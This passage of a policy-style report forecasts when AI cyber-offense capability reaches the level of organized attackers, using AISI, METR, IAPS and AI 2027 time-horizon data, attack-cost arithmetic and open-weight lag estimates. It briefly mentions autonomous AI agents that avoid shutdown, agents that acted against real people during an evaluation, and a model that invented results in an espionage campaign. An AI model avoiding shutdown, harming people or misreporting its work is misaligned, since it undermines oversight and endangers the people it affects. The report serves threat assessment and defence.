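A fixed token budget can also make growth look slower than it is. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from more tokens, so the limit holds them back more than older ones. Suppose the horizon doubles twice in a year when measured with a small budget, and a larger budget would make the older model's horizon 1.5 times as long and the newer model's three times as long. For anyone who can pay for the larger budget, the horizon has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months instead of six (own arithmetic). Lyptus also took the result for GPT-5.3 Codex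 as a sign that it was underestimating the rate of progress.

The limit of 2.5 million tokens in AISI's horizon tests is probably too low to represent what attackers would do. Someone who wants a particular company's model weights has little reason to stop there. In an AISI test of December 2026, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit, and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI chose the limit so that it could compare models over time, and its horizons are best read as lower bounds on what a better-funded user could get from the same models.

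### Software tasks as a stand-in

METR measures time horizons on software engineering, which AISI describes as related to hacking but broader. Writing and debugging code are a large part of building attack tools, so a model that improves at one should usually improve at the other. METR is also a separate organization that uses its own tasks, so if the two series grow at similar rates, a quirk of AISI's tasks is less likely to explain the growth AISI found.

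The recent rates are close. AISI fitted METR's 80% horizons for models since late 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. AISI notes that METR's selection of models differs slightly from its own.

Software tasks are a better proxy for how fast the hacking horizon grows than for its current length. The six-minute hacking horizon from the 2025 project was about a tenth of METR's software horizon at the time, a gap of 3.3 doublings. Some of that gap may come from whose times were used to measure task length. The project based its longest times on the winning teams in hacking competitions, who are presumably faster than the developers METR hired. A task that takes a winning team one hour might take an ordinary professional three, so using the winning team's time would make the same model's horizon look shorter.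 Hacking may also be harder for models, because a wrong step can ruin an attack without giving much feedback, whereas a programmer can usually run the code and see what broke.

The table compares the series. "Not given" means the source for the doubling time does not give a token budget or period.

| Series | Domain | Reliability | Tokens per attempt | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
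| AISI, November 2025 estimate | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 2.5 million | Not given | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | Hacking | 80% | 2.5 million | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder | Hacking | 50% | 2 million | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder | Hacking | 50% | 2 million | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, long-run trend | Software | 50% | Not given | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
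| METR's data, as fitted by AISI | Software | 80% | Not given | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview |

AISI's estimates give the best comparison between hacking and software, because AISI fitted both, using 80% horizons over about the same period. The doubling time was 4.7 months for hacking and 4.2 months for software. Lyptus's 9.8 months for hacking and METR's seven months for software are also comparable, because both describe 50% horizons since 2019. Hacking horizons grew more slowly than software horizons in both comparisons, though the difference in AISI's estimates, which cover the period since late 2024, is small enough to be noise.

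Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months and AISI's of 4.7 months are only loosely comparable. The estimates differ in reliability, starting date, tasks and token budget, so the one-month gap is weak evidence that they disagree. Comparing Lyptus's 9.8 months with AISI's 4.2 months for software would be misleading, because most of that gap comes from the years before 2024. Averaging AISI's earlier estimate of eight months with its 4.7 would also be a mistake, because the later estimate replaced the earlier one.

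A reasonable single range for the recent doubling time is four to six months, which includes every fit in the table that starts in 2024. The hacking fits in that range do not include the April 2026 jump, so growth could also be faster.

### The newest usable starting point

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a hacking horizon for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any later model. This may be partly because AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during a test, and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The more basic problem is that horizon tests need harder tasks with reliable human completion times, which are slow to produce.

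The newer tests show clear progress but don't give a time horizon. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved a hardened cyber range in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But results from a single range can't show how success changes with task length.

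The models' own running times can't serve as time horizons either. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, so using them would rank the slower model higher.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If all the scenarios had the same length and s were 1, the logistic formula would put that length at 2.7 times GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon and 0.7 times GPT-6 Astra's, which would make GPT-6 Astra's horizon almost four times as long, or about two doublings (own arithmetic). This estimate is crude because there are only ten scenarios and their difficulty varies. It also gives only the ratio between the two horizons, not their length in hours.

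Irregular's results also show that progress is uneven. On shorter tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every attempt, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. An attacker on a well-monitored network badly needs evasion, but a horizon that averages over many skills would rise even if evasion did not improve.

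*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. That estimate is of no use here because the tasks are not hacking tasks and an attacker would have no reason to impose that restriction.

The newest usable starting point is therefore a lower bound of eight hours from April 2026, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The evidence for it is strong at 50% reliability and reasonable at 80%, though the 80% result is based on only six tasks. A forecaster who needs an estimate with an upper limit has to use Lyptus's older figure for February, about three hours at 50% reliability with two million tokens. Lyptus's figure of 10.5 hours with ten million tokens is closer to how an attacker would use the model, but retrying may have inflated it.

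Any estimate of the horizon for December 2026 has to include growth that nobody has measured. If the horizon was eight hours in April and has since doubled every 4.7 months, it would now be about 26 hours. With AISI's older doubling time of eight months, it would be 16 hours (own arithmetic). The toy forecast's 10-hour starting point would have been sensible in early 2026 but is probably too low for the end of the year.

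## Two published projections and how they have fared

Two published projections extrapolate AI hacking horizons to the level of organized attackers. In a March 2026 report, IAPS projects that AI will reach that level between late 2028 and mid-2030. Dean, writing in April 2025, projects that AI systems will do the work of 250 top hackers in August 2027. The two projections nearly agree on the horizon at the end of 2026 and differ mainly in how fast it grows afterward. For December 2026, Dean gives a horizon of 5 hours of work for a team of five, and IAPS's figures imply about 6 hours of work for one expert (own arithmetic).

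### A month of work by 2028 to 2030

The IAPS projection concerns AI agents that run whole operations without human supervision, including finding their own computing power and avoiding shutdown. Such an agent should at least match an OC3 operation, a lower bar than the tens of experienced hackers in the Just Security article.

A forecast of when AI could replace staff doesn't need to require full autonomy, though. IAPS cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical operations against about 30 targets. Those attackers had handed much of their labor to AI but were still far from meeting the IAPS threshold.

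IAPS's rough target is for AI to complete, with 50% reliability, a task that would take a professional one working month, or about 192 hours. It runs the calculation separately for two skill sets. It uses METR's software horizon as a proxy for the work of keeping an operation going, such as setting up servers and secure communications, and AISI's hacking horizon as a proxy for the attack itself.

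| | Software engineering | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 6 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Starting date | December 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) | About mid-2025 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 8 months |
| Doublings to one month of work | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Time needed (own arithmetic) | 34 months | 57 months |
| One-month target | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Six-month target | Mid-2030 | Early 2032 |

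In the hacking column, the target is 144 times as long as the starting horizon. Reaching it takes 7.2 doublings, or 57 months at eight months per doubling. A six-month target would add only 2.6 doublings, so a sixfold error in the target moves the dates by 18 to 21 months. The starting date is partly a guess by IAPS, because AISI's report covered models released through October 2025. If the starting horizon comes from an October model, the hacking date moves to the summer of 2030.

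IAPS calls the result "a suggestive sketch" and gives several reasons for doubt. Doubling times may change, and they differ between kinds of task. Some steps allow only one attempt, so 50% reliability may be too low. GPT-5.2's horizon is 6 hours 34 minutes at 50% reliability but 55 minutes at 80%, a gap of 2.8 doublings, which would move the software date from late 2028 to mid-2030 (own arithmetic). Retries can make the date earlier, since attackers developing an exploit can often fail without consequence. IAPS notes that a model with a low success rate may still be useful to them if each attempt is cheap.

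The caveat with the largest effect, which IAPS notes, is that if an agent needs every skill, it becomes feasible only once the last of them reaches the threshold. Taken literally, this rules out the early end of the window, because only software skills would be sufficient in late 2028, and hacking skills would not be until 2030. The complete agent could take longer still, because neither test covers long-term operational security, coordination among many agents, or changes of strategy against an opponent who fights back.

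METR found that time horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, although they doubled at a similar rate. Starting that far behind would add 37 to 47 months and delay the one-month target to 2031 or 2032 (own arithmetic). That is probably too pessimistic for hacking, since an agent can do much of its work through typed commands, but IAPS expects reconnaissance to depend heavily on using graphical interfaces.

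The growth rates are as doubtful as the target. IAPS reports that the best software horizon rose from 11 minutes in June 2024 to 6 hours 34 minutes in February 2026. That is 5.2 doublings in 20 months, or one in less than four months (own arithmetic). The seven-month doubling time in its projection is METR's average since 2019. Two data points are weak evidence for a new rate, but a projection that used the recent pace as its fast case would have had a much earlier first date.

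### From contest problems to teams of hackers

Dean's forecast is part of a scenario in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates most AI research during 2027. The figures describe OpenBrain's best internal model, which may be more capable than any model on sale. The forecast has four steps.

It begins with Cybench, a collection of 40 problems from four professional-level hacking contests. The fastest human team took from 2 minutes to 25 hours per problem. Dean gives the AI up to ten submissions on each problem and limits its computing costs to the wages a human would earn for the same work. Extending past scores along a logistic curve gives projected scores of 40% for December 2024, 80% for December 2025 and 100% for December 2026.

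The second step converts these scores into a "hacking horizon", the forecast's 50% horizon for a five-person team. Contest problems are more clearly specified than real targets, so Dean equates a success rate of nearly 100% on contest problems with 50% on real hacking tasks of the same length. Contestants also know that every problem has a solution. Dean supposes that a team on a real task would try about five equally long approaches before one worked, and therefore divides the horizon by five. A perfect score on problems of up to 25 hours becomes a horizon of 5 hours.

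That factor of five is a guess, and it may count failed approaches twice, because the length of a real task is defined as the time the team takes, which should already include them. Without the correction, a perfect score would correspond to 25 hours, or 2.3 doublings more.

Once Cybench is saturated, Dean extends the horizon using the "AI R&D progress multiplier", how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. The fourth step converts the horizon into a number of people, measured in top-hacker-equivalents. The table gives the published figures for OpenBrain, along with doubling times calculated for this report.

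| Date | Research multiplier | Hacking horizon | Doubling time since the previous date | Hackers matched on an 8-hour task | Hackers matched on a 200-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05 | 10 minutes | – | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 50 minutes | 5.2 months | 1 | Under 1 |
| December 2026 | 2 | 5 hours | 4.6 months | 3 | Under 1 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 24 hours | 1.8 months | 15 | Under 1 |
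| August 2027 | 25 | 400 hours | 1 month | 250 | 10 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200,000 hours | 2 weeks | 100,000 | 6,000 |

August 2027 is the worked example. A task that takes five people 400 hours contains 2,000 hours of labor. Spread over an 8-hour day, that is the work of 250 hackers, and over a 200-hour month it is the work of 10. (The same rule gives 5,000 for the last entry in the table instead of the published 6,000, a difference of a few days at that pace.)

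Dean does not say when these numbers pass the headcounts of RAND's tiers, so the next table is this report's own interpretation. It assumes steady exponential growth between the published dates, and its last column uses the total hours estimated earlier for each tier (6,700, 200,000 and 6 million).

| Tier | Headcount matched for one day | Headcount matched for 200 hours | Total hours of the operation matched |
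|---|---|---|---|
| OC3, 10 people | March 2027 | August 2027 | September 2027 |
| OC4, 100 people | July 2027 | Late September 2027 | November 2027 |
| OC5, 1,000 people | September 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028, if the pace holds |

By any of these measures, AI labor goes from matching a criminal gang to matching the staff of a top-priority state operation in about three to six months. The one-day column is the weakest basis for a crossing date, because no RAND tier describes a team that works for a single day. The last column fits the tiers better, but using it means assuming that an AI that can complete one very long task can do the same hours of work just as well when they are split into many separate tasks.

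### Where the conversion is weak

A top-hacker-equivalent requires the AI to complete 95% of tasks, but Dean calculates it from a 50% horizon without adjusting for the difference. A 95% horizon is about 14 times shorter than a 50% horizon if the failure rate is constant, and 19 to 46 times shorter if a curve like METR's extends that far (own arithmetic). The 400-hour horizon projected for August 2027 would shrink to between 9 and 30 hours, too short for the AI to replace even one hacker on a 200-hour task. The number of hackers it would replace for a day would fall from 250 to between 5 and 19.

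This error changes the scenario's crossing dates very little, but only if the predicted acceleration happens. The gap is about four to five and a half doublings, which the AI would close in 7 to 11 weeks at the scenario's autumn 2027 pace. At AISI's measured doubling time of 4.7 months, closing it would take between a year and a half and just over two years (own arithmetic).

Team size is a smaller problem than it looks. Dean notes that larger teams include weaker members and have less time to work through a problem in sequence, but may gain from specialization and parallel work. Unsure how to model this, Dean assumes that the two effects roughly cancel out. If doubling a team instead raised its output by only 74%, about 665 hackers would be needed to do in a day what five people do in 400 hours, so the inefficiency of large teams makes the AI look better. If doubling raised output 2.3-fold,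 130 would be enough. The figure for a 200-hour task changes far less, from 12 hackers in the first case to 9 in the second (own arithmetic). The 200-hour figure is therefore safer to use when forecasting months-long operations, although some work can't be sped up by adding people.

The most serious weakness is that the growth after December 2026 comes from the scenario and not from hacking data. In OpenBrain's figures, the horizon rises roughly as the 1.7th power of the research multiplier (this report's fit to the last four dates). Between April and August 2027, the multiplier rises fivefold and the horizon almost 17-fold. Dean publishes no formula, and the figures for the fictional Chinese company fit this pattern less well.

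It is reasonable to expect hacking to improve faster if AI speeds up AI research in general, but the size of the effect is an assumption. The multiplier also depends on events in the story. According to a footnote, it would have been 27.78 instead of 25 in August 2027 if China had not sabotaged American research. If the horizon were 5 hours in December 2026 and kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would reach 400 hours in mid-2029 instead of August 2027 (own arithmetic).

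### What has happened since

Cybench scores have risen faster than Dean predicted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 89% on single attempts. Dean had predicted 80% for December 2025, with ten submissions allowed. Mythos Preview scored 100% in April 2026, eight months before Dean's date for a perfect score.

Claude Opus 4.6 may have met the prediction even earlier. It scored 100% on single attempts according to the system card, but about 100% with up to 30 tries per problem according to AI World. Either way, the prediction came true early, unless the runs exceeded Dean's cost limit, which we can't tell from the scores alone. By the forecast's own conversion, the best AI therefore had a hacking horizon of at least 5 hours in April 2026.

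The forecast growth rate for 2025 and 2026 has also held up well. Dean's horizons imply doubling times of 5.2 months in 2025 and 4.6 months in 2026. AISI later measured 4.7 months, and Lyptus, according to The Decoder, measured 5.7. Peters (2025), in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, describes the self-funded project that found a doubling time of about five months in June 2025, two months after the forecast appeared. These measurements are reasonably independent of the forecast, and they support its first two years much better than its third.

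The length of the horizon is harder to grade. In June 2025, Peters measured a horizon of 6 minutes, compared with about 22 on the forecast path (own arithmetic), but he gave public models one attempt per task, while the forecast describes unreleased models with ten. In April 2026, the forecast path was at 1.5 hours of a five-person team's time, which contains up to 7.6 expert-hours. AISI's results for the same month put the 50% horizon at eight hours or more of one expert's time. That is slightly ahead of the forecast if each team member adds a full share of labor, and far ahead if the extra members add little.

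However, AISI's tasks are small and self-contained, so Dean would presumably discount success on them as mere success on contest problems. On balance, the hacking horizon seems to have been roughly on schedule in the spring of 2026.

Some of the progress since then may be a one-time jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. Early comparisons that found the two models about equal had often used an older version of Mythos Preview. If growth returns to its former rate from this higher level, forecasters should make their dates some months earlier but keep the same doubling time.

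The hacking half of the IAPS projection was out of date almost immediately. Its assumptions implied an eight-hour horizon in about March 2027, but AISI's results put the best model at or above that level 11 months earlier. In February 2026, a month before the IAPS report, AISI had internally estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, but its published work still gave eight. Using 4.7 months instead of eight would bring the hacking date forward by two years, to spring 2028 (own arithmetic). The software half also looks too slow, since AISI's fit to METR's data since late 2024 gives a doubling time of 4.2 months instead of seven.

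Neither of these results bears on the IAPS argument about missing skills. In March 2026, IAPS judged that AI systems could not yet automate a sophisticated attack from start to finish. Soon afterwards, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. But the network was small and undefended, and the model started with access to it. AISI was still working on tests with active defenses, so this success is weak evidence about whether AI could carry out a months-long operation against a real opponent.

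### How the AI 2027 team grades itself

The group behind the scenario has assessed its own predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but the group prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. On hacking, the report commented only that AI seemed very strong at assisting people and that its ability to work alone was unclear. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall estimate to roughly 70–90%.

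An outside scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker*, is broadly consistent with this. It counts 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 are still emerging or not yet testable. The count weights easy and difficult predictions equally.

At 70–90% of the predicted pace, Dean's figures for August 2027 would be reached 3 to 12 months late, counting from April 2025 (own arithmetic). But an overall pace is a poor guide to this forecast, because hacking scores are ahead of schedule while the speedup of AI research, which produces the whole surge of 2027, is behind.

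AI Futures Project attributes the shortfall in research speedup mainly to having overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. It now puts the speedup at the end of 2025 near its original figure for the start of the scenario. The August update still ranks this measure well below most of the others. If research does not accelerate as the scenario assumes, the forecast could be right about the hacking horizon in December 2026 but wrong by years about when that horizon reaches 400 hours.

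### Other dated forecasts

Government assessments tend to give a date but no threshold that anyone could check. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make intrusions more effective and more frequent through 2027. The NCSC judges that only highly capable attackers are likely to use the full potential of frontier AI in advanced operations in the near term. This forecast is about who benefits first and would fit either projection.

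Koch offers a forecast of his own in three periods:

- In the first six months, he expects more convincing phishing and faster use of published software flaws.
- From 6 to 18 months, he expects semi-autonomous reconnaissance and help with combining exploits.
- From 18 to 36 months, he expects criminal services to package AI agents so that more attackers can run multi-step campaigns, while capable groups use AI to find flaws and develop exploits.

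The forecast's last period ends in 2029 and overlaps with the IAPS window. But the forecast gives no number of attackers, task length or success rate, so it has no crossing date to compare. More usefully, it predicts that most criminals will buy better services rather than become elite hackers. If so, a small gang could get the equivalent of a larger team's work without running the AI itself.

The dated forecasts closest to a staffing threshold are about programmers. The AI 2027 team defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026. In the August update, his teammate Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of one by January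 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would make the dates later.

The August update also gives less weight to the time horizon in forecasting, partly because nobody knows which horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to replacing the engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If today's uplift were 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030 (own arithmetic).

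A similar forecast for attackers would not require a choice between one month of work and six, because the threshold would be a measured gain in a team's output. It would require measuring how much faster skilled attackers work with AI. Criminals and intelligence agencies are unlikely to answer a survey, but penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, could take part in controlled trials. Those trials would still have to account for participants misjudging their own speed. Anthropic's staff estimated their average coding uplift at 4x in April 2026, while a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, a range METR considered too low.

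## When attackers can afford and obtain the AI labor

Dean's dates describe one company's best internal model, and the IAPS window describes when any AI system can do the work. Attackers may get the same labor later, because they also have to pay for it and obtain a model that can do it.

### The budget condition

An attacker can afford an operation's labor if

expert-hours needed × price per successful expert-hour ≤ budget

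The break-even price is the most an attacker can pay per hour of AI labor and still afford an operation of the tier above. It equals the attacker's budget divided by the hours that operation takes. We calculated the prices in the table from RAND's upper budget limits and the hour totals estimated earlier.

| Attacker's budget | Labor it wants to buy | Break-even price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| OC2, $10,000 | OC3, 6,700 hours | about $1.50 |
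| OC3, $1 million | OC4, 200,000 hours | $5 |
| OC4, $10 million | OC5, 6 million hours | about $1.70 |

These prices are far below what skilled people cost. An OC4 operation takes thirty times as many hours of labor as an OC3 operation, so a gang that can spend $150 an hour on an OC3 operation can spend only $5 an hour on an OC4 operation. AI labor at half the price of human labor would save the gang money but would not move it up a tier.

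The $5 figure assumes that the gang spends its whole budget on labor and wants the largest OC4 operation. If it spends half the money on other things, such as one Chrome exploit at the price RAND mentions, the break-even price falls to $2.50 an hour. If it wants only a thirty-person operation, which takes 60,000 hours, the break-even price rises to about $17. Skipping a tier is much harder, since an OC3 budget covers an OC5 operation's hours only if each costs 17 cents or less (own arithmetic).

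### What the price has to include

The price of a model's tokens is only part of the price of its labor. Failed attempts cost money too, somebody has to check the results, and people have to direct the work:

price per successful expert-hour = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ (success rate × task length in expert-hours) + supervision per expert-hour

Suppose an attempt costs $40, checking it costs $10, and the model succeeds half the time. Each success then costs $100 on average. If the task would take an expert 20 hours, that is $5 per expert-hour before supervision. A supervisor who costs $50 an hour and spends one hour on every ten expert-hours of AI work adds another $5, for a total of $10. At the prices in the table, supervision can easily cost more than the AI.

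The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 shows why attackers can't leave out human supervision. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes human operators stepping in at only a few decision points. But the model exaggerated its findings and invented results, so people had to check them. If people did a tenth of the work in a full OC4 operation, it would take them 20,000 hours, or a year's work for all ten members of an OC3 group. If they did a fifth, the group would need twenty members (own arithmetic). These shares are only illustrative, because the estimate that AI did 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work is not a measurement of hours.

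The formula also fails for tasks the model can't do. METR (2026) points out that the spending needed to reach a given score is finite only if the model can reach that score. An average success rate of 50% may combine tasks the model can do cheaply with tasks it can't do on any budget.

### What AI hacking costs now

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC reported in March 2026 that a full attempt at a realistic simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. The best public models completed more than half of the scenario, but none finished it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones", a 32-step range, costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which is probably about the same as the NCSC's £65. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the range.

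Dividing $85 by 20 hours gives $4.25 per expert-hour, already below the gang's break-even price, but this counts a failed attack as a success. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the range's goal as taking data from a protected internal database, with credit given for nine milestones along the way. If half the steps counted as half the work, the price would be $8.50 per expert-hour (own arithmetic), but an attacker who stops halfway still doesn't have the data.

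Later models do finish, with success rates of six and seven in ten for the strongest closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private), according to a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. At $85 per run, those rates imply a cost of about $7.10 and $6.10 per successful expert-hour. At a success rate of one in ten, the cost would be $42.50 per successful expert-hour (own arithmetic). The $85 comes from older models, though, and the strongest ones may well cost more to run.

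GPT-6.2 Astra's result on AISI's hardened range is better for this purpose, because the cost and the success rate come from the same model. If the hardened range would take an expert at least 20 hours, like the older one, the model's median run cost of $168 comes to at most $8.40 per successful expert-hour, given its success rate near 100% (own arithmetic). The model used fewer tokens than the limit on the older range, but its tokens cost about $2.30 per million, compared with $0.85 for the two Opus models.

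At $8.40 an hour, an OC3 gang's $1 million budget buys about 119,000 expert-hours of AI labor, or 60 people's work for a year. That is more than half the labor in the largest OC4 operation and about twice that in a thirty-person one. An OC2 hacker's $10,000 buys 1,190 hours, less than a fifth of the labor in an OC3 operation, and an OC4 agency's $10 million buys about a fifth of the labor in an OC5 operation (own arithmetic). On price alone, a gang is closer to affording the next tier's labor than a lone professional or an intelligence agency is.

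These calculations optimistically assume that AI could do all of the larger operation at the price of a simulated one. CAISI notes that the older range contains an intentional attack path and does not penalize actions that would trigger alerts. Attacking a real target would probably take more tokens per hour of useful work, and checking and supervision would add to the cost.

Cheap models could instead lower the price. A 100-million-token run costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range, so it didn't complete the attack. But a model at that price would meet the OC2 hacker's break-even price of $1.50 if it completed just 4% of such attacks (own arithmetic). An attacker with many possible victims could accept that success rate, but one who wants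 a particular company's weights could not.

### How fast the price is falling

Published estimates of the yearly price decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold. They differ mostly because researchers hold different things fixed and because only some count the tokens a model uses.

Epoch AI found that the price per token of models matching an older model's benchmark score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4 scored higher at 12 cents.

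A lower price per token saves little if the new model generates far more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, and fitted a trend to the total while controlling for the score. They included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The software engineering result is based on only 21 data points, and none of the tests covers hacking.

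Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that costs fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. According to the paper, the earlier data on token prices is not ideal evidence, because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably vulnerable to models having seen the test questions in training. In one example, a score of about 27% on a hard mathematics test took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Because the newer model cost more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold, which is a pace of about fivefold a year (own arithmetic).

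Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then measured how posted token prices changed at a given capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), but it did not fall in the last seven months. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but couldn't tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. In the November 2026 version, Zhu withdrew a per-task result reported in an earlier version.

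Zhu's figure is low partly because it averages over the whole market, whereas an attacker can pick the cheapest adequate model. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two capability thresholds, and those prices fell about 37% and 57% a year. The remaining differences are that Zhu's main index does not account for how many tokens a task takes, and that its period includes 2026, when the decline may have stalled. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but cautions that the per-task data cannot be used to test it.

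The disagreement changes the date a lot. The time for a price to fall to a target is

months = 12 × log(present price ÷ target price) ÷ log(yearly factor of decline)

The table applies this to two cases (own arithmetic). In the first, a new capability costs $50 per expert-hour when it first appears and must fall to $5. In the second, today's cost of $8.40 must fall to $1.50 before an OC2 hacker can buy OC3's labor.

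| Yearly decline | Basis | $50 to $5 | $8.40 to $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | Within Epoch AI's range for tokens | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, fast end | 12 months | 9 months |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, slow end | 17 months | 13 months |
| 40% | Zhu, main estimate | 54 months | 41 months |
| None | Flat price | Never | Never |

A flat price is a realistic assumption for an attacker who always wants the newest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because new models were bigger and reasoned at greater length, while the price of matching older models' performance fell. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) also found that prices for flagship, mid-range and economy models have followed sharply different paths, although the median price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early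 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026.

But a more expensive run may do more work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the longer tasks models complete are not more expensive relative to what a human would charge for them. It acknowledges that the long tasks models succeed on are probably the ones that happen to be cheap. It then capped AI spending at fractions of the human cost, from a quarter down to a thirty-second, and concluded that progress at a fixed cost is just as fast. A gang that buys as many hours of labor as a larger tier uses can pay a thirtieth of its own hourly budget for each hour, which is very close to the lowest cap. If the result holds for hacking, an attacker wouldn't have to wait long for an affordable version of each new capability.

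AISI's tests provide a little direct evidence on hacking. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. At these rates, costs would fall 15-fold in a year for the first pair and 9,000-fold for the second (own arithmetic), so a trend fitted to two models is unreliable. Tasks that weaker models always solve are also likely to be easy. Still, costs fell faster in both pairs than in Zhu's index.

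The most defensible central forecast is that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, because this range accounts for the number of tokens used and is based on the cheapest models. Zhu's 40% is a sensible slow case, especially since prices in the first half of 2026 showed no sign of falling at the faster rate.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's July 2026 comparison measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates. The main test had 70 short tasks at four difficulty levels, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran the models on its cyber ranges, including ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each on "The Last Ones".

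GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

The summary slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek's model is. The model did worse on the 32-step range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best at hacking even then, so it lags by more than seven months on long attacks. AISI gives the ranges less weight because there are few of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. But long attacks are the more relevant test for higher-tier operations.

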